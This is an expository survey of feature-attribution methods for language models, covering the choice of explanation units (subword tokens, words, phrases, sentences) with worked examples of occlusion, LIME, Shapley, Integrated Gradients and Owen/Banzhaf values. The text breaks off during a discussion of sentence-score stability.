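# Units of explanation and the evaluation of feature attribution for language models

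## What feature attribution does

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. These techniques give each part of the input a number, the attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. For language models, the scores are usually shown as text with some words shaded darker than others.

Engineers use feature attribution largely for debugging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Attribution scores revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone did not. The predictions rested partly on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class.

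### From text to a number

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often only parts of words. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these embeddings through a stack of layers that mix information between positions.

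A language model's last step depends on its task. Much of the older research used classifiers built on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Such a classifier converts its final representation into one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. A generative model does the same for every token in its vocabulary, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The model then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the computation.

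Feature attribution explains a single number, written f(x) for an input x. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the sentence "The film was not good". An attribution score of 0.30 for "good" is a claim that the word's presence raised this probability by 0.30, compared with some situation in which the word was absent. The claim applies only to this model and this sentence.

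To keep the arithmetic small, let only "not" and "good" receive scores while the other words stay put. Suppose the classifier behaves as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.90 |
| The film was good | 0.05 |
| The film was not | 0.60 |
| The film was | 0.50 |

### Methods that remove words

Occlusion, also known as erasure or leave-one-out, is the simplest method. It removes one unit, runs the model again, and records how much the output falls. "Not" scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and "good" scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied occlusion to the recurrent networks of the time, using film reviews. They found that some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead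 comedy of the summer", a very positive review.

Occlusion can miss important parts of the input when they are redundant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that if two parts play the same critical role and either would suffice, removing one at a time doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the newsgroup study, removes many random combinations of words instead. It runs the model on each resulting text and fits a linear model to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. These amounts are the attribution scores. Texts closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the scores depend on this weighting. If a text's weight halves with each missing word, fitting the four rows above gives "not" a score of 0.60 and "good" a score of 0.05.

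Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let N be the set of n units and v(S) the model's output when only the units in S are present. The score of unit i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when unit i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula averages the change from adding unit i over every order in which the units can be added. Adding "good" before "not" moves the output from 0.50 to 0.05, a change of −0.45, and adding it after "not" moves the output from 0.60 to 0.90, a change of +0.30. The average for "good" is therefore −0.075, and the same calculation gives 0.475 for "not".

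Occlusion and Shapley values therefore give "good" opposite signs, though neither contains an error. Occlusion measures the effect of "good" only alongside "not", where it makes the review more negative. The Shapley value also counts the effect of "good" when it appears alone.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of units, which means over a million subsets for twenty units, so in practice people estimate them by sampling. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values, and proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values under one particular weighting. LIME's default weighting, a heuristic, does not have this guarantee.

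### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods score tokens using the model's gradients instead of rerunning the model on altered text. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for every token. Saliency uses the gradient or its size as the score, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

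A gradient can understate an input's importance when the output has already levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 0.993, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes a decisive input look nearly irrelevant.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by collecting gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

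$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, one adds up the gradients at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. Each embedding has many dimensions, so one then sums over them to get a single score per token.

For the example sentence, let a and b scale "not" and "good" from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the output be 0.50 + 0.10a − 0.45b + 0.75ab, the simplest smooth surface through the four probabilities. Gradient × input then gives 0.85 for "not" and 0.30 for "good", the same as occlusion. Integrated Gradients gives 0.475 and −0.075, the same as the Shapley values. A real network's output is a more complicated function, and these matches no longer hold.

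Attention weights, a different kind of quantity, are the proportions in which each position in a transformer draws on the other positions. The model computes them on every run, so they need no extra computation. They are an incomplete measure of importance because they are never negative and so cannot show that a word counted against the output. They also describe only one of the routes by which a token can influence the result. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the latter objection in 2017 about recurrent networks with attention. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky later proved that, outside a degenerate case, raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any choice of payoff. Other researchers defend attention as one useful piece of evidence among several, which seems reasonable.

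### Completeness

An attribution method has the completeness property if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

In the example the baseline is "The film was", and the difference to share out is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Complete in general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | no |
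| LIME | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | only with special weights |
| Shapley values | 0.475 | −0.075 | 0.40 | yes |
| Gradient × input | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | only for linear models |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.475 | −0.075 | 0.40 | yes |

The last column follows the survey by Sarpong and Commey. Their list of complete methods also includes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide it up. Plain saliency and attention weights are not complete. Attention weights add up to one at each position, whatever the model's output.

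Completeness makes it meaningful to say that a word accounts for a certain amount of the output, but it fixes only the total credit, not how that credit is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Both splits are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Mathematicians have tried to settle such choices by proving that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. Shapley values have such a proof. For Integrated Gradients, other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and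 Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new proofs from different sets of axioms. Since the two methods disagree, choosing between them still requires choosing which axioms to accept.

Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the output change was 56% of the output change with 20 points on the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The router keeps switching sub-networks along the line, and the resulting jumps in the output have no gradient. Holding the router's choices fixed cut the gap to 17% at 200 points. The size of the gap was only weakly correlated (−0.26) with how well the scores picked out tokens whose removal changed the output, so completeness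 is a poor guide to the quality of a ranking.

### What "absent" means

Every method described here except raw gradients and attention compares the text with a version in which something is missing. Text has no obvious equivalent to blacking out a region of a photograph, so whoever runs the method has to choose how to represent what is missing.

The example above deleted words. If "good" is instead replaced with "bad", and the classifier gives "The film was not bad" a negative probability of 0.25, the occlusion score of "good" rises from 0.30 to 0.65, although the model and the original sentence are unchanged. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They admit that this baseline corresponds to no valid text, but justify it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

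Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend replacements that keep the text natural. In "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", changing only "Palm" produces a city that does not exist, so they would replace the whole name with another city's. Another option is to average over possible replacements. Lundberg and Lee define the output with missing features as the model's expected output given the remaining features, although their practical approximations often treat features as independent, and words depend on one another. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in context.

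Sarpong and Commey argue that scores *should* change with the baseline, because a different baseline means a different comparison. That is right, but it also makes a heatmap hard to interpret when its baseline isn't stated.

### Which output to explain

The number to explain is usually obvious for a classifier, but there are more options for generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) observes that each step of generation is a classification over the vocabulary. Any method for classifiers can therefore be applied to each step. The older methods are still used. For example, the analysis tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) offers saliency, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

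Suppose a chatbot receives the film sentence with the question "Positive or negative?" and answers "Negative. The reviewer disliked it." One can explain a single next token, here "Negative". One can also explain the whole response y, through its log-probability given the prompt x:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the t-th token of the response, and y_{<t} is the sequence of response tokens before it. Miglani and colleagues use this sum when the user specifies a response.

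A third possibility is to explain why the model produced one token rather than another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) studied GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-Neo (2021) on prompts such as "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which accounts for the "-ing" form but not the choice of verb. Contrastive scores, computed for the difference between "barking" and "crying", pointed to "dog". Across a set of grammatical tests, contrastive scores generally agreed better than ordinary scores with the words that determine the correct grammatical form.

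In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models, to explain the preference for a wrong token over a right one. The scores were informative for only some failures. Under strict criteria, they could find a clean pair of tokens to compare in just 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

When feature attribution explains a single generated token, the tokens the model has already written are part of the input, so they can receive scores too. In Nguyen's tests on short factual questions, they received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the question itself. A reader who wants to know which part of the *prompt* mattered can easily misread a heatmap of these scores. Rankings of the same prompt tokens also differed noticeably depending on whether the method explained the generated token's logit,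 probability or log-probability, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

### Units and tests

An explanation also depends on the choice of unit, the piece of text that receives a single score. When "not" and "good" were scored separately, the scores differed between methods, even in sign. Removing "not good" as one phrase gives a single score of 0.40, which avoids the question of whether "good" should be positive or negative but provides no information about either word individually.

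The other choice is how to judge the scores. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap that highlights "not good" would convince almost any reader of the film review, even if the classifier had responded to the word "film".

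## Subword tokens and whole words

The tokenizer sets the smallest unit that an attribution method can score, and that unit is often smaller than a word. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", in which the tokenizer splits "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". An attribution method then returns four scores for these two words.

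### Why tokenizers split words

Subwords are a compromise between whole words and single characters. A vocabulary of whole words becomes enormous and still lacks many words that turn up later, while a vocabulary of single characters turns every text into a very long sequence. Altinok (2026) describes both problems for Turkish in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*. Subwords let a model handle an unfamiliar word as a sequence of familiar pieces while keeping the vocabulary at a fixed size. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) gives that size as about 30,000 entries for BERT and 100,000 for GPT-4 (2023).

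There are two common ways to build such a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. The unigram method starts from a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful until it reaches the target size. Both methods rely on statistics, not grammar, so a piece may have no meaning of its own.

The token became the default unit of attribution for practical reasons. Each token has its own embedding, so a gradient method yields one score per token without any further decision. But readers think in words, although linguists have never agreed on what a word is. Pimentel and Meister (2024) note in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that "mother-in-law" is usually one word by grammar and several by sound. They follow the usual convention in language processing of separating words at spaces and similar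 marks.

### Turning subword scores into a word score

The simplest way to get a score for a word is to combine the scores of its tokens. One can add them up, average them, take the largest, or keep only the first token's score and ignore the rest. Suppose a classifier judges the sentence "The film was uninspired and dull", and the tokenizer splits "uninspired" into three pieces that score 0.2 each, while "dull" is a single token with a score of 0.4 (again, the numbers are invented):

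| Rule | "uninspired" | "dull" | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | "uninspired" |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | "dull" |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.4 | "dull" |
| First subword | 0.2 | 0.4 | "dull" |

Only the sum preserves completeness, because adding scores in groups doesn't change their total. In the example, the token scores and the summed word scores both total 1.0. Under the other three rules, the word scores total 0.6, leaving 0.4 unassigned to any word.

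The rules differ more when the pieces' scores have opposite signs. If "un" scores 0.5 and the other two pieces score −0.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0.2 and the mean is about 0.07. The maximum and first-subword rules both give 0.5, the score of the prefix alone.

Recent papers use different rules to combine token scores. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, summed SHAP values to compare two classifiers that flag biased news sentences, choosing the sum because it preserves additivity. *TokenShapley* (2025) also sums Shapley values over sets of tokens. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the mean to select a text's most important words and leaves out punctuation tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also averages when it pools tokens into sentences. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*,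 took the maximum when comparing explanations of BERT classifiers with human rationales, so a word counted as important if any of its pieces did.

Summing doesn't guarantee completeness either, because the token scores may not be complete. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used attribution scores from GPT-2 (2019), Llama 2 (2023) and Phi-2 (2023) to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They summed subword scores into word scores, but each subword score was the length of a vector, which is never negative. Such sums are a reasonable measure of a word's overall influence, but they do not divide the model's output among the words.

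### Long, rare and inflected words

Common English words are mostly single tokens, so the choice of rule mainly affects names, technical terms and rare words. In languages that build long words from many parts, it affects much of the text. Altinok gives the Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), which splits into "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from). It comes from a sentence meaning "We left our houses and returned to Ankara", in which "ve" ("and") is the only word that stays in one piece. The sentence's fertility, or average number of tokens per word, is 2.17, counting the full stop as a word.

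Averaging would favor "ve" here. If the model relied only on "ev", with a score of 0.4, and ignored the three endings, the mean for "evlerimizden" would be 0.1, so "ve" would rank higher with a score of 0.15. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* argues for the mean on the grounds that it makes a word's importance independent of tokenization, but this holds only if the word's influence is spread evenly over its pieces.

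The sum has the opposite bias when scores cannot be negative. If every token receives at least 0.1, a four-token word scores at least 0.4 and a one-token word at least 0.1. Signed scores suffer less from this because small errors partly cancel. The maximum also favors words with more tokens, but less strongly, because the largest of four noisy scores tends to exceed a single one.

Words are not comparable units across languages. An English heatmap can give "from", "our" and "houses" separate scores, but Turkish expresses all three in one word, so a word-level heatmap gives them a single score.

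### Scoring the word directly

Another option is to treat the word as a single unit from the start. Amara and colleagues suggest averaging as one way to handle split words for now, and propose that SHAP-based methods eventually treat a word's tokens as one player in the game. This would also save computation, because grouping twenty tokens into twelve words leaves only 4,096 subsets to run.

Scoring a word directly can give a very different result from summing the scores of its pieces. Suppose a model gives some next word a probability of 0.80 after the "Himalayas" sentence, 0.75 without "ayas", 0.70 without "Himal" and 0.20 without either. Occlusion gives the two pieces scores of 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.15, while removing the whole word gives 0.60. Occlusion is weakest when inputs are redundant, as these two pieces largely are.

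Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide real examples in *DePass*, which introduces a method that splits a model's internal state into one part per unit and follows the parts through the layers. They worked with Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024. The scores below are contributions to the logit of the model's answer:

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
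| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |

DePass scores are complete at both levels. In the prompt about Catalonia, the scores add up to about 26.2 either way, so the credit that "Catalonia" loses when it is treated as a single unit goes to the other words. This happens because DePass uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the parts. The softmax gives every part some share, and merging two parts changes all the shares. Two complete sets of word scores can therefore disagree, so a heatmap of words needs a note on whether its scores were computed directly or summed from token scores.

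### When the output word has several tokens

The same mismatch arises in the output when the word to explain spans several tokens. The usual approach is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. The product is the correct probability for that sequence of tokens, but it can overstate the probability of the word.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can produce word probabilities that add up to more than one, as Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. This happens because the tokenizers of the GPT models, Pythia, Mistral and many others attach a space to the front of a word's first token, so nothing in the token marks where the word ends. In Oh and Schuler's example, "I was a matron in France", GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". The probability of "mat" therefore includes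 all the cases in which the model would go on to write "matron", and "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", however odd "I was a mat" may be. If the model is certain to write "mat" and then certain to write "ron", "mat" and "matron" both get a probability of 1.

They and Pimentel and Meister independently arrived at the same correction. For a word w with tokens s₁ to s_k after a context c, it is

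$$p(w\mid c)=p(s_1,\dots,s_k\mid c)\times\frac{P(\text{new word next}\mid c,w)}{P(\text{new word next}\mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends there, meaning that the next token starts a new word or the text stops. The denominator is the same probability for the last word of the context. The context's last word is already known to be complete, so the calculation must exclude the possibility that it continues.

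Suppose that after "I was a" the token "mat" has a probability of 0.010, and that after "mat" the token "ron" has a probability of 0.90 and a new word has a probability of 0.08. The uncorrected probabilities are 0.010 for "mat" and 0.009 for "matron". If the probability of a new word is 0.98 after "a" and 0.99 after "matron", the corrected probabilities are about 0.0008 and 0.0091, so "matron" is about eleven times as likely as "mat". The correction needs no extra run of the model because the same pass produces all these probabilities.

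With this error, attribution explains the wrong probability. A heatmap for the uncorrected probability of "mat" would mostly show why the model was about to write "matron". The error also affects the score for the next word, "in". The model assigns some probability to "ron" at that position, which leaves less for "in", so the score for "in" includes part of the improbability of "mat" as a whole word.

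Some tokenizers mark the end of a word instead of its beginning, and the plain product is usually correct for these tokenizers. Pimentel and Meister list exceptions, such as a last word that has no end marker. The correction also depends on how words are defined. Someone who treats the "'s" in "word's" as a separate word must count it among the tokens that start a word.

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use this correction in feature attribution. It studied models that translate English speech into French, Italian and Spanish, to find which parts of the audio made a model choose a feminine form over a masculine one, or the reverse. In one case the model wrote the Italian "studentessa" (female student). The plain product gave this word a probability of 0.899 and the masculine "studente" 0.908, so the form the model did not write looked more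 probable. "Studente" is also the first token of "studentessa", and the correction reduced the probability of "studente" as a whole word to 0.004.

However, the whole dataset contained fewer than ten such reversals. Conti and colleagues also tested the explanations by removing the highest-scored parts of the audio and counting how often the translation switched gender. The plain product and the corrected probability did about equally well in all three languages. Taking the k-th root of the product, to avoid penalizing words with many tokens, did significantly worse in French. The correction therefore matters little for averages over a dataset, but it matters a great deal when comparing two words where one begins with the other, such as "student" and "students", as contrastive explanations of grammar often do.

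### Subwords or words?

The argument for keeping subword scores is that they show what the model responds to. In the "Catalonia" example, nearly all the credit goes to "Catal", which a single score for the whole word would not show. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high-scoring piece can be what triggers the model's memory of the full word.

Negative prefixes seem an even better example, since a score for the "un" in "unintended" could show whether the model used the negation. But this works only if the tokenizer makes the prefix a separate token. Truong and colleagues tested tokenizers on 2,089 English words with negative prefixes or suffixes. The best one, T5's, kept the affix as a separate token only about 75% of the time. BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", but GPT-4's splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal", so no token corresponds to the prefix.

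The models performed surprisingly well. Small ones identified negated words with over 93% accuracy after training on the task. For the larger ones (Flan-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-4), Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between correct splitting and accuracy on the negated words. Adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", made correct splits more common and raised every model's accuracy, so splitting still had some effect. But when Truong and colleagues attached negative affixes to made-up words, as in "dis-roagly", the models did poorly even though the affixes were intact. The models apparently rely heavily on recognizing the whole word. A low score for "un" is therefore weak evidence that a model missed a negation, and a high score for "antic" does not measure the importance of "anti-".

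Words are the better default unit for comparing explanations with human rationales and across models, ideally with words scored directly. Human annotators mark words, so tests against their rationales need word scores, or else labels copied onto every subword, as Mihaila did for training. Models with different tokenizers also need a shared unit before anyone can compare their explanations. Subword scores are more useful for debugging, for example to find out whether a strange tokenization caused an error.

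Most software still leaves the choice of unit to the user. SHAP's text explainer returns token scores, so Ghosh had to build a separate step to group them into words. On the output side, the Inseq library multiplies token probabilities by default, according to Conti and colleagues. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of the same name with a granularity setting that offers tokens, words or sentences. Words are the default because subwords and special tokens can be hard to interpret. In the paper's comparison, Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP all lack such a setting. Captum does let users define units by hand, as Miglani and colleagues did when they treated "Palm Coast" as a single name.

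## Phrases and sentences as units

Scoring whole words avoids meaningless fragments, but a model may respond to a cue that spans several words. *CafGa* (2025), which presents an interactive explanation tool, gives the example "made it worth it", where the praise comes from the whole phrase rather than any one word. An attribution method can give a single score to such a phrase, or to a sentence or paragraph. *CafGa*'s tool lets users start from words, sentences or paragraphs and mark out their own spans.

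### The case for larger units

Larger units also require less computation. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, counted the units in SQuAD 2.0, a collection of Wikipedia passages. An average passage has about 138 words but five sentences, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words and about 34 subsets of sentences. Running the model 20 times therefore covers more than half of the sentence subsets and practically none of the word subsets. For longer prompts, testing every subset of sentences still takes a lot of computation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works with prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, which have between 32,768 and 16.8 million subsets, and samples at most 1,000 of them.

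Another advantage is that removing a sentence leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges every normal sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer when the verb is missing. A method that deletes "was" from "The food was nice" would then measure a flaw that never affects normal text.

To measure how much removing text shifts a model's representations, they removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 passages. They then compared BERT's representations of the original and altered passages using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns one set of points into another. The distance was 4.1 for missing sentences and 8.6 for missing words. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier to tell altered passages from intact ones. For most language models,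 it did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing, but much better when five words were missing. RoBERTa (2019) was an exception, since the classifier could still detect many of the missing sentences from its representations.

Rychener and colleagues also tested the resulting explanations on a benchmark in which a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, and the sentence containing the answer counts as the correct explanation. With ten runs of the model per passage, their sentence-based method scored 89 out of 100 for finding that sentence, against 38 for LIME with word scores summed by sentence. LIME reached 58 with a hundred runs. The benchmark suits sentence units, though, because the correct explanation is always a whole sentence. Ten runs are also far too few for LIME to fit scores for 138 words.

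### What a sentence score hides

A larger unit's score doesn't show which word in it mattered. Sometimes this does little harm. In a negative film review that Rychener and colleagues examined, word scores highlighted "worst", while sentence scores highlighted the sentence containing it, which also showed that the reviewer meant the villain and not the screenplay. But for the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", a sentence score would have highlighted a line of text without showing which word was the faulty cue. *TokenShapley* objects to sentence units because users often want to trace a specific number, year or name.

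Opposite effects within a sentence can also cancel out. If "superb" raises the output by 0.4 and "dreadful" lowers it by 0.4, a sentence containing both may score close to zero, the same as a sentence that had no effect on the output. A method that compromises by finding the important sentences first and then scoring the words inside them would skip this sentence. Rychener and colleagues point out that such a method saves computation but still produces unnatural text once it starts removing words. Sarpong and Commey add that hierarchical methods require someone to choose the levels in advance.

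The best unit depends partly on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's output to earlier parts of the conversation, and compared words and sentences as units on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). Attention-based scores worked better with sentences, probably because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and function words, and averaging over a sentence smooths this out. Another method, AttnTrace, was more accurate with words, but using them required so many more runs of the model that it was impractical at scale.

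### Direct and summed scores

As with words, removing a whole phrase or sentence gives it a direct score, while adding up its tokens' scores gives it a summed score. Removal methods allow both, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* notes for sentences, but gradient methods can only combine token scores.

Direct and summed scores can differ even when both are exact Shapley values. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "New", "York" and "Times" are all present, and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the tokens are added in, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the last one is added, so that token gets all the credit for that order. Each token comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

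If we treat "New York" as one unit, only two orders are left. Each unit comes last in one of them, so "New York" and "Times" both score 1/2. When "New" and "York" were separate units, their scores summed to 2/3. The score of "Times" has also changed, from 1/3 to 1/2, although the word itself has not. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and both correctly describe the same classifier on the same text. The choice of units therefore affects how much credit each part of the text gets, as well as how finely the text is divided.

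The gap can be much larger. If the output needs all n tokens, a phrase of k tokens has a summed score of k/n and a direct score of 1/(n − k + 1). With ten tokens, a nine-token phrase has a summed score of 0.9 and a direct score of 0.5. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) derives the direct score for voters who merge into a bloc, and finds that merging reduces their combined power when every vote is needed.

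*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives a general formula based on dividends. The dividend of a set of tokens is the output they produce together beyond what its smaller subsets already produce. In the example "The film was not good", "not" has a dividend of 0.10, "good" has −0.45, and the pair has 0.75. These add up to 0.40, the total that the scores must sum to. Shapley values divide each dividend equally among its tokens, so "not" gets 0.10 + 0.375 = 0.475.

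Suppose a dividend belongs to t tokens, and q of them lie inside a phrase. The phrase's summed score includes a share q/t of the dividend, and its direct score includes 1/(t − q + 1). The difference is

$$\frac{q}{t}-\frac{1}{t-q+1}=\frac{(q-1)(t-q)}{t\,(t-q+1)}$$

This is zero if the phrase contains only one of the interacting tokens (q = 1) or all of them (q = t). Direct and summed scores therefore differ only when at least two tokens inside the phrase interact with at least one token outside it. Interactions between just two tokens never cause a difference. In the film example, the direct and summed scores of "not good" are both 0.40.

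When the whole text is divided into sentences, scoring the sentences directly splits each dividend equally among the sentences involved. Summing token scores instead splits it in proportion to how many tokens each sentence supplies, which favors long sentences.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, studied the same choice for numerical tables. They proved that direct and summed scores agree if the groups of inputs are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Neither condition is realistic for the sentences of a text. In simulations with simple models, the gap grew as the inputs became more correlated. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores, which also take far more computation. With 50 inputs in five groups, direct scoring cuts the number of terms to compute by a factor of more than 10¹³.

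### Can the two levels agree?

This mismatch has long been known. According to *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025), Shapley noticed that his values do not carry over when one game is built out of others. Guillermo Owen introduced a variant in 1977 that does carry over. Owen values divide the credit among the phrases first and then within each phrase.

Another compromise is to use Banzhaf values, which average a unit's effect over all subsets of the other units, with equal weight for each subset. Adding "New" changes the newspaper classifier's output for only one of the four subsets of "York" and "Times", so its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

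| Score | "New" | "York" | "Times" | "New York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, three tokens | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 (summed) |
| Shapley, "New York" as one unit | | | 1/2 | 1/2 (direct) |
| Banzhaf, three tokens | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 (summed) |
| Banzhaf, "New York" as one unit | | | 1/2 | 1/2 (direct) |
| Owen | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 (both) |

Banzhaf and Owen values both have drawbacks. The three Banzhaf scores add up to only 3/4, so they are not complete. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) considers a broad family of scores that average a unit's effect over subsets. In this family, only Shapley values are complete, and only Banzhaf values add up when two units merge, so no member has both properties. But Banzhaf values don't add up for longer phrases. If the output needs four tokens, the separate scores of three of them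 sum to 3/8, while scoring them directly as one phrase gives 1/2. Owen values are complete and agree at both levels, but the score of "New" depends on the decision to group it with "York".

Neither direct nor summed Shapley scores show whether the members of a group duplicate one another's role. Kępczyński and Skibski consider a game in which A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Both methods give the pair A and B a score of 1, and the pair A and C the same score. Yet removing A and C stops all production, while removing A and B stops only half. Kępczyński and Skibski instead remove the members one at a time and add up the score each has just before its removal, which gives the pair A and B 0.5 and the pair A and C 1. This method seems better for finding the group of words whose removal would do the most damage.

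### Are sentence scores more stable?

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared token and sentence scores on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 232 | 10 |
| Medical | one of five conditions, from a medical abstract | 184 | 8 |
| Wiki | promotional or neutral Wikipedia article | 2,603 | 117 |

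The experiments used four classifiers of the BERT family, namely BERT from 2018 and RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa from 2019. The main results are for SHAP with direct sentence scores. The experiments also included summed scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Zafar and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in their random starting weights. On IMDB and Wiki, the two models made the same prediction for at least 96% of texts, so their explanations should be similar. The second test compared a trained model with an "untrained" one, in which every layer after the encoder had random weights, so the explanations should differ. In both tests, they took the top 25% of units from each model and divided the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one.

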